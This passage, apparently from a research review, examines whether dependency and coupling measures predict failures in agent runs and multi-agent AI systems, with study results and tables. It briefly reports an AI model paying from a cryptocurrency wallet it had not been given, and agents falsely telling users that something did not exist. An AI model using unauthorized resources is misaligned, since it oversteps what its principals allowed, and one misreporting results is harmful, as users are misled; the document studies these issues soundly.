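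|---|---|---|
| **Files flagged** | 1,627 | About 7,200 |
| **Vulnerable files caught, out of 290** | 145 | About 200 |
| **Flagged files with no known vulnerability** | 1,482 | About 7,000 |
| **Share of flags that are false alarms** | 91% | 97% |

Some of the false alarms might be files with vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered, but there is no way to tell from these data.

The invented score would still help someone choose which files to check. They would have to open about 11 files to find a vulnerable one, compared with about 56 if they checked at random. That would save a lot of time if each check took a few minutes. But a company that refused to release any flagged file would hold back ten harmless files for each vulnerable one and still release the other 145 vulnerable files.

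For half of its flags to be right, the score would have to catch the same 145 files while wrongly flagging only 145 harmless ones. That would cut the share of harmless files it flags from 9.3% to 0.9%.

Overall accuracy would be misleading here. The score classifies 90% of the files correctly, but labeling every file safe would be correct for 98.2% of them without identifying any unsafe files.

File size also affects how much work the score saves. If the flagged files were five times as long as the others on average, reviewers would have to read 36% of Chrome's code to find half of its vulnerable files.

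### Do well-aligned teams write fewer bugs?

Gokpinar and colleagues studied a car maker's warranty records and found more repairs where engineers communicated less than the links between their subsystems required. Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 25 large open-source projects and didn't find one (*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, 2021).

The researchers looked for pairs of developers who had changed the same file, or two files that depended on each other, within the same three months. They counted a pair as aligned if the two developers had also communicated by email or on the project's issue tracker. They scored each file by comparing its aligned pairs with its unaligned ones. They tried three definitions of a dependency: links in the code, files that developers tended to change together, and files whose comments used similar terms.

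The communication patterns were not random, because they differed from those in randomly rewired networks. But alignment had little connection with the number of bugs per line or the amount of code that developers changed. It rarely accounted for more than 10% of the combined weight of the model's variables, and better alignment went with worse results almost as often as with better ones. Comparing alignment in one period with quality in the period before or after did not change these results. Size again mattered more than structure, as only lines of code and the number of developers had a consistent effect.

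Mauerer and colleagues recorded whether developers exchanged messages, but not whether they discussed anything important. Their scores may also have varied too little to reveal a modest effect. In HBase, a database project, at least half the files had the worst possible score. Open-source developers can read one another's code and public discussions without sending a message, which engineers in separate offices of a car company may not be able to do.

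The finding weakens the case for measuring alignment as an early warning of bugs, at least in open-source projects. It doesn't rule out the mirroring hypothesis, which isn't about bugs.

### When coupling predicts cost

Coupling may be better at predicting how hard a system is to change than whether it will fail. *A Methodology for Operationalizing Enterprise IT Architecture and Evaluating its Modifiability* (Lagerström, MacCormack and colleagues, 2019) mapped the computer systems of a pharmaceutical company's research division. The map had 1,157 dependencies among 407 components, which included applications, databases and the business groups that used them.

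The staff responsible for 77 of the applications estimated how much work it would take to deploy, upgrade, replace, decommission or integrate them. They chose among six ranges, from less than a tenth of a person-year to more than two person-years. Each range covered roughly twice as much work as the one below it.

Applications in the core averaged almost one range higher than the others, after the researchers accounted for factors such as whether an outside vendor supplied the application. Adding core membership to those factors raised the share of variation the model explained from 18% to 26%. The number of direct links was a weaker predictor and added nothing once core membership was in the model. An application's centrality within the core didn't improve the prediction either, although central components in the Apache cycles had more bugs.

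The researchers checked whether application size could explain the result, using 60 applications with known numbers of files and lines of code. Neither measure had a significant effect, and the results for coupling remained similar, though some were less certain in the smaller sample.

These costs were estimates made by people who may already have thought of certain applications as badly entangled. Sturtevant's study of recorded work at one company offers some support. In a simulation based on that data, Sturtevant estimated that a typical developer would produce about half as much code after moving from peripheral files to the core, though the underlying effect was barely statistically significant.

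An application that is expensive to change isn't necessarily more likely to fail. Staff may leave an entangled application alone for years because of the expense, which means they introduce fewer new bugs. But when they have to replace a component or fix a security flaw, the work will take longer, and a security flaw will remain until they finish.

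## Does dependency structure predict failed agent runs?

Zhao used 3,114 recorded agent runs from six collections to test whether adding dependencies to simple counts, such as the number of steps, improves predictions of failure. It did in three of the six collections, but the gains were fragile. Within each collection, randomly rewired links predicted failure about as well as the real ones.

### What Zhao recorded about each run

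Zhao draws each run as a graph with two layers. The execution layer shows which agent acted and in what order. Any trace records this. The dependency layer shows which earlier steps each step relied on. Traces rarely record these dependencies explicitly, so Zhao grades every link by the evidence for it.

| Grade | Evidence for the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | The trace shows both steps using the same thing | An agent edits a file that it opened earlier |
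| **Declared** | Added logging records what each step read and wrote | The planner's log lists the stored results in its prompt |
| **Inferred** | An analyst assumes the link | Every step used everything before it |

All the links in the six collections were observed. Zhao never mixed grades in one graph, so we don't know whether giving more weight to links with better evidence would help.

The nodes in these graphs are single steps, whereas a design structure matrix lists components. A step can rely only on earlier steps, so the graph never contains a cycle. If the referral assistant's planner repeats its lookup loop five times, the graph shows one long chain. Zhao's results are therefore not a test of cyclic groups, the measure with the best evidence in ordinary software.

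Four features, each divided by the number of steps, summarize the dependency layer. Suppose the help desk takes ten steps to answer a customer. It runs five searches, writes a draft from all the results and checks it. The writer revises the draft using the first draft and the checker's comment, the checker reads the revision, and the system sends it.

| Feature | Definition | In this run |
|---|---|---|
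| **Density** | Links per step | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| **Depth** | Links in the longest chain, divided by steps | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| **Blast** | Largest share of the run that relies directly on one step | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| **Audit** | Largest share of the run that one step relies on directly | 5/10 = 0.5 |

Zhao compared these features with run size, measured by the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. In three collections, these four counts are so closely related that they measure only run length.

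Both the features and the counts come from finished runs, so Zhao's model predicts an outcome that it wasn't given but that has already happened. This is less useful than a warning while the agent is still working.

### Gains in three collections

The scores below are ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Zhao calculated the gains from unrounded scores.

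| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Run size alone | With dependencies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **tau-bench** | 660 | Database tasks, such as airline bookings | 0.619 | 0.665 | +0.046 |
| **SWE-agent** | 600 | Fixing software | 0.628 | 0.713 | +0.085 |
| **SWE-Gym** | 376 | Fixing software | 0.663 | 0.804 | +0.142 |
| **OpenHands** | 600 | Fixing software | 0.698 | 0.695 | −0.004 |
| **tau2-bench** | 278 | Database tasks | 0.722 | 0.706 | −0.015 |
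| **AgentRewardBench** | 600 | Using websites | 0.765 | 0.756 | −0.009 |

Dependencies seem to improve failure prediction most where run size predicts failure poorly. But the gain is the score with dependencies minus the run-size score, so a low run-size score tends to produce a larger gain by arithmetic alone. Zhao couldn't show that the pattern was stronger than this arithmetic would produce.

The three gains also shrank or disappeared under further checks.

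| Collection | Original gain | Each task's runs kept together | Curved effect of run length allowed | Richer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **tau-bench** | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.046 | +0.018 |
| **SWE-agent** | +0.085 | −0.011 | +0.125 | +0.065 |
| **SWE-Gym** | +0.142 | Not testable | −0.006 | +0.012 |

The SWE-agent runs come from only 35 tasks. If some runs of a task are in the training data and others in the test data, a model can do well by recognizing the task. The gain vanished when Zhao kept all runs of the same task on one side of the split. SWE-Gym has only one run per task, so this check isn't possible there.

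SWE-Gym's gain came instead from the original model's assumption that each extra step changes the risk in the same way, whether a run has ten steps or a hundred. Once Zhao allowed the effect of length to be nonlinear, the dependency features added nothing. A nonlinear model using run size alone scored 0.832, compared with 0.804 for the original model with dependencies.

The richer baseline also counts reads, writes and the different files or records an agent used, so it captures the agent's activity but not which steps depended on which others. All three gains over this baseline were still positive, but small.

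Zhao also resampled the tasks at random to see how much each original gain depended on which tasks a collection included. The 95% interval for the gain was +0.084 to +0.217 for SWE-Gym and −0.005 to +0.100 for tau-bench, which includes zero. SWE-agent had too few tasks with a successful run to calculate an interval. Against the richer baseline, the intervals for both tau-bench and SWE-Gym included zero.

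The tau-bench result held up best, but its runs come from four different models in equal numbers. If a weaker model fails more often and also looks things up differently, the dependency features could predict failure partly because they differ between models. Zhao didn't separate this explanation from an effect of dependency structure itself.

### When every step depends on all earlier steps

An agent's prompt often contains everything that has happened so far, but a step doesn't necessarily rely on every earlier one. A dependency layer that links each step to all earlier steps contains no information beyond the length of the run.

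In a run of n steps, the second step has one link, the third has two, and the last has n − 1. The total is

0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

The longest chain passes through every step, so it has n − 1 links. All n − 1 later steps rely on the first step, and the last step relies on all n − 1 earlier ones. Dividing by n gives the four features:

Density = (n − 1)/2

Depth = blast = audit = (n − 1)/n

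Every ten-step run therefore has 45 links, a density of 4.5 and 0.9 for each of the other features, whether it succeeded or failed.

These assumed links can still appear to improve a prediction. On SWE-Gym they scored 0.828, compared with 0.804 for the real links, because they happened to give the model a curved function of run length that it had been missing. In the other five collections they didn't improve on run size.

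The problem also occurs in runs with few links. If each step relies only on the one just before it, a ten-step run has nine links instead of 45. Density and depth are still (n − 1)/n, and blast and audit are 1/n, so all four depend only on the number of steps, n. This chain scored 0.827 on SWE-Gym without using any information about what the agent read.

A team can check its dependency features by comparing runs of equal length. If those runs always get the same values, the features only restate length. Real links passed this check, but their number still rose with the number of steps, so they should also be compared with a run-size baseline.

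### Rewiring the links

Zhao then tested whether it mattered which steps were linked. In a degree-matched control, each step relies on the same number of earlier steps as before, but these are chosen at random. The help desk's revised draft would still rely on two earlier steps, but they might be two of the searches instead of the first draft and the checker's comment.

Zhao preregistered a prediction that the real links would do better, but they didn't. The differences within the six collections ranged from −0.007 to +0.011 and averaged −0.0003. The real links did best on tau-bench, but about 9% of 200 random rewirings did at least as well there, and the p-value was 0.54 after correction for testing six collections.

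A second prediction was that the real links would beat the simple chain by more than 0.02 in most collections. This also failed, since they did so in only two of the six, and the chain scored higher in three.

The control can reveal a difference only in depth and blast, because density and audit depend only on how many earlier steps each step relies on, which rewiring doesn't change. The significance test was also weak outside tau-bench. Zhao drew only 25 rewirings for each of the other five collections, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/26, or 0.038, while the strictest threshold in the correction was 0.05/6, or 0.008. None of those collections could have passed, however well the real links did. More rewirings probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion much, though, because the measured differences were so small.

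Zhao limits the null result to these collections, links, features, control and type of model, and says it doesn't show that the choice of links is irrelevant. A neural network given the whole graph did score 0.047 better on tau-bench with real links than with rewired ones, but the rewiring kept only the total number of links. The improvement could therefore have come from information about how many earlier steps each step relied on.

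The original gains may have come from the number of things each step read. If so, that count could predict failure about as well as a full dependency map, and would be much easier to collect.

### Predicting failures in a new collection

A company scoring a new agent may have no failures of its own to learn from. Zhao simulated this by training the model on five collections and testing it on the sixth, holding out each collection in turn.

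Run size alone did worse than chance on tau-bench (0.436) and SWE-Gym (0.359) because the relationship between length and failure that the model had learned from other collections was reversed in these two. Dependency features alone scored above chance in all six collections, from 0.563 to 0.663. But adding them to run size improved the score in three collections and lowered it in the other three, including a drop from 0.766 to 0.643 on web tasks.

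The result also depends on the type of model. When Zhao used a model that can fit curves, predictions from the dependency features alone fell below chance in four of the six collections.

In this test, real links outperformed rewired ones by an average of 0.028, with the largest lead on SWE-Gym. But the training data included two other collections of software repairs, and when Zhao removed them, rewired links did better on SWE-Gym.

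| Training data for the SWE-Gym test | Real links | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|
| **All five other collections** | 0.590 | 0.481 |
| **Only database and web tasks** | 0.343 | 0.379 |

Real links had no reliable advantage in any collection where similar tasks were removed from the training data. Removing them also removed a lot of data (1,200 runs for SWE-Gym), so the reversal could be due to the loss of similar tasks or to the smaller amount of data. Either way, a team scoring an unfamiliar kind of agent will probably need some labelled failures from that kind.

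### Scoring a workflow before it runs

A dependency map that developers draw before release shows the planned connections between components. Zhao also ran an exploratory test closer to this situation, using 28,006 examples from FLORA-Bench. Each example consists of a workflow of connected agents, a task, and whether the workflow succeeded.

Zhao first predicted failure from the numbers of agents and links, then added measures of the workflow's shape, such as its longest path and the most links into or out of any one agent. Adding these measures raised ROC-AUC from 0.567 to 0.662 in one group of programming tasks and from 0.621 to 0.691 in one group of exam-style questions. In the other six groups, the changes ranged from −0.005 to +0.010, and none was distinguishable from zero.

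Both gains came from workflows generated by the same program, and the half of the groups generated by the planner showed no gain. Zhao also didn't adjust for tasks and workflows that appear more than once. The test gives some reason to study planned connections further, but not to rely on a score based on them.

### Tracking uncertainty through a run

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao et al., 2026) reports better results for a graph method called RUPA, which gives each step an uncertainty score. The score starts from how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words or, for a tool's response, from signs of trouble such as an error or an empty result. RUPA then adds uncertainty from earlier steps, giving more weight to recent steps and to certain types of link.

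Some of those links aren't dependencies. The strongest type, at 0.95, joins steps that repeat similar actions. Links for feedback about a failure get 0.85, and links that only show one step following another get 0.35. An agent that tries the same broken command five times therefore creates strong links, even if no attempt relies on another.

The researchers tested RUPA with six models on database, command-line and general research tasks. It had the highest average ROC-AUC for every model, from 0.577 to 0.861. They also tested versions of RUPA with parts removed or replaced, using one of the six models, MiniMax-M2.7.

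| Version | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| **Full RUPA** | 0.718 |
| **Half the links removed** | 0.705 |
| **Best competing method** | 0.694 |
| **Random links** | 0.681 |
| **No graph** | 0.678 |

Here the real links clearly outperformed random ones, unlike in Zhao's main test. Zhao attributes the difference to the strength of the control. On tau-bench, Zhao's real links led by 0.051 when the control placed the same number of links at random, but by only 0.011 when the control also preserved each step's number of earlier sources.

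None of the five competing methods was a simple count of steps, either. An agent that gets stuck tends to repeat itself and run longer, so some of RUPA's advantage could come from run length.

RUPA's main strength is that it can work before a run ends. Ma and colleagues tested it on partial runs and found that its lead was especially large when it had only a small or moderate part of each run. Some tests used a fixed percentage of the run, which a live monitor couldn't do because the final length isn't known until the run ends. Others used a fixed number of steps, which is more realistic.

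They also let agents propose several actions at each step and take the one with the lowest uncertainty score. With Qwen3.5-27B, success on command-line tasks rose from 10.5% with random choices to 21.3%, while the best competing method reached 15.0%. So the score can help an agent choose its next action, whether or not dependencies are the reason it works.

### Finding the cause afterwards

Graphs have also helped with failure attribution, which Qi and colleagues describe as identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step. Attribution differs from prediction because the investigator already knows that the run failed.

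*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each failed run into a graph of what later steps took from earlier ones. Another agent then follows the links backwards and checks them against the original log. With Claude Opus 5, this method found the exact step that caused the failure in 69 of 125 runs (55.2%), compared with 58 (46.4%) when the model only read the log. On a second set of runs, from hand-crafted agent systems, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.3%.

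Much of the benefit came from letting the agent explore the graph. When the model received the same graph all at once, it found the right step in 50.4% of the runs. The method helped most with errors that were harder to trace. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy on errors at the fifth step or later rose from 10.8% to 40.5%.

Errors tend to occur early, so a step's position is a fair baseline for this task. Zhao found that a simple model based on position ranked the right step first in only 15.9% of runs from the same benchmark, so the influence graphs capture much more than how early a step occurs. But the graph builder links two steps when the later one reused earlier work in a way tied to what went wrong, so these links can't be drawn before the failure.

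*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) links types of error instead of steps. Its graph connects error A to error B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A. For some links, the researchers repaired A in a recorded run, kept every tool result the same, and had a language model continue the run to see whether B disappeared. In one case, fixing formatting errors reduced later failures to handle context.

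A language model uses the graph to find the errors in a failed run. It makes a first list, then looks again for errors that tend to follow those on the list. On one benchmark, this raised GPT-oss-120B's F1 score from 25.8% to 37.2%. F1 is high only if the model finds most of the real errors without reporting many false ones. Four of the five models compared did worse with a random graph than with the original graph, though both had the same number of links.

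The graph was better at identifying which errors occurred than where they occurred. It was built using the benchmark's own labelled errors, but F1 still rose by 1.9 to 12.4 points when Hou and colleagues built it from 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. These results support using dependencies to investigate failures, but they can't show how often the same patterns appear in successful runs, which a warning system would have to take into account.

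### Changing the architecture

Comparing recorded runs can't show what would have happened if the same agents had been connected differently. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) changed the connections directly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing a single agent and four multi-agent architectures on six benchmarks, with nine models and 260 configurations in all. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same for each architecture.

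| Architecture | How agents communicate | Finance tasks | Planning tasks | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | – | – | – | 1.0 |
| **Centralised** | Through an orchestrator | +80.8% | −50.3% | 4.4 |
| **Hybrid** | Through an orchestrator and with each other | +73.1% | −39.1% | 5.1 |
| **Decentralised** | All with each other | +74.5% | −41.5% | 7.8 |
| **Independent** | Not at all; a program joins their answers | +57% | −70.0% | 17.2 |

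The percentages are changes in success relative to the single agent. The same connections greatly helped with finance and seriously hurt planning, so no score based on connections alone could have predicted both results. Finance tasks divide naturally, for example into news, company filings and operations. The planning tasks, set in the game Minecraft, often need a few steps in order. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item faster than a team, which used its budget on messages about the work.

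The error amplification figures estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. The figure of 17 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean that they failed 17 times as often. By the study's other measure, which compares failure rates directly, the multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. It considers n agents that each do a separate part of a task and fail with probability p. If any unchecked error spoils the result, the whole system fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times p. With three agents and a 10% error rate, the system fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one agent. If an orchestrator catches half the errors, the failure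 rate falls to 14.3%. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents, so under these assumptions the ratio could not exceed four.

The ranking is still informative because it contradicts what one would expect from a coupling score. The independent architecture, with three agents and a program that joins their answers, has a propagation cost of 7/16, or 44%. The centralised architecture, with an orchestrator and three agents that all affect one another through it, has a propagation cost of 100%, yet it had much lower error amplification. A dependency map doesn't distinguish links that carry corrections from links that carry mistakes.

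An orchestrator helps only if it checks what it passes on. In Xie and colleagues' codeword experiment, agents had no reason to doubt the codeword, and it reached every agent in the hub arrangement.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success. It explained 36.0% of the variation in configurations it hadn't seen, using only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Adding 16 parameters for measures of coordination, such as message frequency and error amplification, and their interactions raised this to only 37.3%. Error amplification had no clear effect of its own (p = 0.658).

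The full model was more useful for choosing an architecture, picking the best one for 87% of unseen configurations, compared with 54% for a model based on capability alone. But one of its main inputs was how well a single agent did on the task. When a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse. A team would therefore have to run the single agent first, even if it had a dependency map.

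*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) objects that this model doesn't separate task size from architecture. Task size could help explain why an architecture that worked for finance failed at planning, but not why one architecture did better than another on the same benchmark, since every architecture received the same tasks. The paper also cites experiments in which moderately sparse communication worked best, because it limited the spread of errors while still letting agents share useful information. If that holds generally, a team that tried to minimize its coupling score could make its system less reliable.

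### Failed tasks and harmful ones

Nearly all these studies count a run as failed if the agent didn't complete its task correctly. The tau-bench collection compares the final database with the correct one, and the software collections check whether the agent fixed the reported problem. By that standard, the OpenAI model that paid from a cryptocurrency wallet it hadn't been given would count as a success because the payment completed its task, while an agent that refused to pay would count as a failure.

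*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) deals more directly with harm. It argues that choices such as which agent speaks first, how the system counts votes and which agent has the final say affect safety and fairness more than model size does. It also argues that larger models agree with one another more readily, which would make these choices more important as models improve. As a position paper, it is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence for a particular score.

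Researchers could begin to test for harm with data they already have. In tau-bench, they could separate failed runs that left the database unchanged from those that made a wrong change, such as cancelling the wrong flight, and see whether dependencies predict the wrong changes. But the collection has only 363 failed runs. If 5% involved a serious wrong change, there would be about 18 cases, too few to tell whether four dependency features improve on predictions from run size alone.

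## Which lessons from engineering carry over to AI systems

Coupling scores have found little support in tests on recorded agent runs, so the case for using them on AI still rests largely on evidence from engines, cars and ordinary software. That evidence depends on four assumptions that are roughly true of a car but often false of an AI agent.

| Assumption | Where it holds in AI | Where it breaks |
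|---|---|---|
| **Links are stable, and someone can list them** | Code that runs the same stages every time | Agents that choose tools and partners as they run |
| **Interfaces have specifications** | Fields with a fixed list of allowed values | Free text |
| **Components change slowly** | Models that a company stores and runs itself | Models that a provider can replace |
| **Faults are independent unless a link connects them** | Ordinary code that checks a model's output | Models with similar weaknesses |

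These assumptions weren't strictly true in engineering either. At Pratt & Whitney, for example, teams discovered interfaces that the design experts had missed. How well the lessons carry over to AI depends on how badly each assumption fails there and whether developers can do anything about it.

### Links that an agent chooses

A car's brake pedal connects to the same parts on every trip, but *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports that an agent given the same task again may call entirely different tools. Small differences in a tool's output, or tiny variations in how the hardware does arithmetic, can change what the agent does next.

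Other measurements suggest that the links are often steadier than this. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which used 19 tasks such as scheduling meetings and searching email, describes a pattern in which repeated runs call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. For example, an agent might check the calendar for a different date in each run, which can change the result without changing the dependency map. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents that fixed the model versions and simulated the clock, repeated runs gave the same result for 86.6% of 733 model-task combinations. Those conditions are favourable, since live products have real clocks and changing data.

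Some agents now create their own architecture. Since mid-2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has been able to write a new multi-agent harness (the code that coordinates the agents) for each task, as Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains. These harnesses can run tens to hundreds of agents in one session, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. A map of the system drawn before Claude Code received a task could not show which agents it would create.

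One fix is to map everything the system is allowed to do, as AgentFlow does for code. But a permissive system fills the whole table. Six agents that may all call one another have a propagation cost of 100%, even if only two of them ever do. Wang and colleagues suggest following the code analysis with directed fuzzing, which generates inputs designed to exercise particular paths. This would help separate the paths an agent can take from those that appear only on the map.

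Another repair is to record the links as they form. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes a run-time bill of materials that separates the skills installed on an agent from those made available or activated in a particular run. This record is useful for investigating a failure, but it comes too late to prevent it.

Developers can also require a plan before the run starts. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code workflow is a script people can read and rerun, whereas with ordinary subagents Claude decides turn by turn what to start next. A team could extract a map from each script and block any script that would let a web-reading agent change patient records. However, *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that an agent's parts can change between the check and the request, for example if a model's address now leads to a different model.

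### Valid in form, wrong in meaning

Engineers can often see that two parts don't fit, but two AI components can exchange well-formed data and still interpret it differently. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial service that searches for people by job and company size. The service expects the abbreviation "vp" and a comma between the two ends of the size range.

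| Seniority requested | Company size requested | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

None of these requests produced an error. The second seems to show that companies of that size have no vice presidents. The third is more dangerous because the service ignored the size limit and returned a long, plausible list.

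Li and colleagues sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Bad requests produced an error in all 111 cases where a machine-readable rule defined the allowed values, but the service failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the rule appeared only in prose. In a public collection of 2,501 interface descriptions, 40.1% stated at least one rule in prose that the machine-readable part omitted.

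Across twelve language models, agents detected the silent failure in only 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they incorrectly reported to the user that something didn't exist. Adding the allowed values to the machine-readable description reduced one such error from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose service connected them to the vendors. Monid's validator could reject bad requests before they reached a vendor, so the 111 errors show that a machine-readable rule lets someone catch the mistake, but not that the vendors would always catch it themselves.

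This repair works only when someone can list the possible values, which isn't the case for a doctor's letter or most of what language models pass to one another. Schuler and colleagues propose putting "symbolic seams" between components, which are checkpoints with a declared data format, a numbered version of the rules and a record of each decision. Where a model's output varies, a checkpoint could also test statistical properties, such as whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In principle, changing a component would then require retesting only that component and the checkpoints next to it. Schuler and colleagues haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that verifying the declared interface doesn't guarantee the reasoning that follows.

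Weak specifications make interfaces more important to examine. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. People caught roughly 70% of its silent failures by looking at its output, while the automated checks reported no problem during most incidents. The failures went undiscovered for 13 hours to 60 days, and the longest-lived were between components, where no test ran. This is only one system, but it supports the engineers' habit of looking for failures where parts meet.

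### Models that change under the same name

A car maker knows when it changes a part, but a company that rents a model from a provider may not know when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that developers normally adopt a new version of a software library deliberately, whereas a hosted model can change without a new version number or address.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows how quickly models can disappear or change after they are measured. In September 2025, Facchini tested four models' decisions about investing in invented startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but its overall pattern of biases had changed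 (p = 0.005). No single bias changed enough to pass the strictest test.

A model can be replaced much faster than that. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 was sending requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but the old name kept working. A hospital that had measured its referral assistant in August could have been running a different model eight weeks later without changing any code.

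Silent changes can also affect safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can change which version that name refers to, so a dependency map would have looked the same on both dates.

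Using a more specific name helps, but customers still have to trust the provider. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers. All nine offered versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model being served was the one in its safety report. One DeepSeek name covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. The hosting company Replicate takes a better approach and identifies each version by a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. Companies can also avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on their own servers.

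Some findings about AI models hold up better than others when the models change. In all 16 of Facchini's test runs, across five providers, the models favoured founders from elite universities, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. The form of the bias could also change. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave elite founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have missed most of the new bias. Facchini chose a bias that was large and common to all the models, so other findings may not hold up as well.

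Repeating the referral assistant's 1,600 test runs every eight weeks would be a lot of work. *RADE* (2026) describes a cheaper first check, which is to run both versions on a fixed set of requests and calculate

Drift = requests with a different outcome / all requests.

If 14 of 200 old letters now lead to a different outcome, such as asking a person instead of filing a referral, the drift is 14/200, or 7%. The hospital should run the old version twice, because the same version can give different answers to the same letter. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites earlier tests in which this happened 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so a drift of 7% could be noise. The check would miss a referral that both versions filed but only one sent to the right clinic. The hospital still has to read the 14 letters and score some of the others for accuracy.

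### A coupling measurement that vanished and came back

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) reports that coupling measured between an agent and its evaluator disappeared within about four weeks. The agent chose among 11 answering styles, such as working step by step or thinking outside the box. GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and the agent came to favour the styles that won.

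Liu measured whether the preferences an agent learned on text tasks affected what it then learned on visual tasks, which were mostly described in text:

Coupling = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ / ‖w(visual only)‖

Here w is the list of weights the agent gives to the 11 styles, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. A coupling of 0 means that training on text first made no difference. Counting links wouldn't measure this, because the dependency map would be the same whatever the result.

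| When in 2026 | Runs | Mean coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **May** | 8 | 1.18 |
| **June** | 8 | 0.00 |
| **June 27** | 5 | 1.25 |

Liu requested the same dated version of GPT-4o each time and concluded that a silent update had caused the drop. Liu also argues that the drop is too large for the small samples to matter, and its size does make chance variation between runs an unlikely explanation. But all eight runs in each of the first two batches went through the same intermediary service, so a single fault there could have affected the whole June batch. This makes the study closer to a comparison of two batches than of 16 independent runs.

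The return of strong coupling on June 27 makes a lasting update less likely. Those runs used a different intermediary, and Liu's account is inconsistent about whether any runs used OpenAI's official interface. The exact zeros are also suspicious because the agent picks its styles partly at random, so two separate rounds of training should rarely end with identical weights. The weights would be identical if they never changed, for example because the program couldn't read the evaluator's replies.

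The study gives good reason to date every measurement and repeat surprising ones, but it doesn't establish that coupling really changes within four weeks, let alone how often.

### Faults that need no link

Engineers have long known that a part and its backup can fail together. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe how the failure of one O-ring seal on the space shuttle Challenger led to the failure of its backup. Confidence in the backup had contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather.

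AI models can also fail together even when no link connects them, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A hosted model adds another common cause of failure, since one update can change the planner and the checker on the same day. The map should therefore include shared providers as well as shared models. A team can reduce both risks by having ordinary code or a person make the most important checks.

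Some researchers count similarity as part of coupling. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar. By that definition, five copies of one model could be strongly coupled even with few links between them, so anyone comparing coupling scores needs to check what each score measures.

### From defects to harm

Even if all four assumptions held, the outcomes of interest would still differ, because most engineering studies measured outcomes such as repairs, bugs and design changes, while an AI assessor wants to know whether a product will do something harmful in use.

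Leveson and colleagues use a chemical plant to explain the difference between reliability and safety. A plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that is never built is safe but produces nothing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this kind of safety engineering to AI and argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functionality. A coupling score that predicted failed bookings perfectly could still be useless for predicting unauthorized payments.

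| Inference from a map | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **A change here could affect those components** | Yes | It follows from the links, if the map includes everything the system may do |
| **Test the components in this loop together** | Yes | Testing each one alone can miss what they do together |
| **Code in this loop is likely to have more bugs** | Probably | AI products contain ordinary code like the code already studied |
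| **The product with the higher score will fail more often** | Not yet | The evidence is weak even for ordinary programs |
| **A low score means the product is safe** | No | One harmful link, or one harmful action by a model, may be enough |

The inferences that carry over best are those that help a team decide where to look for problems. Ranking whole products from coupling measurements, or concluding that one is safe, would require new evidence from AI systems, with harm as the measured outcome.

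### Perrow's normal accidents and Leveson's objection

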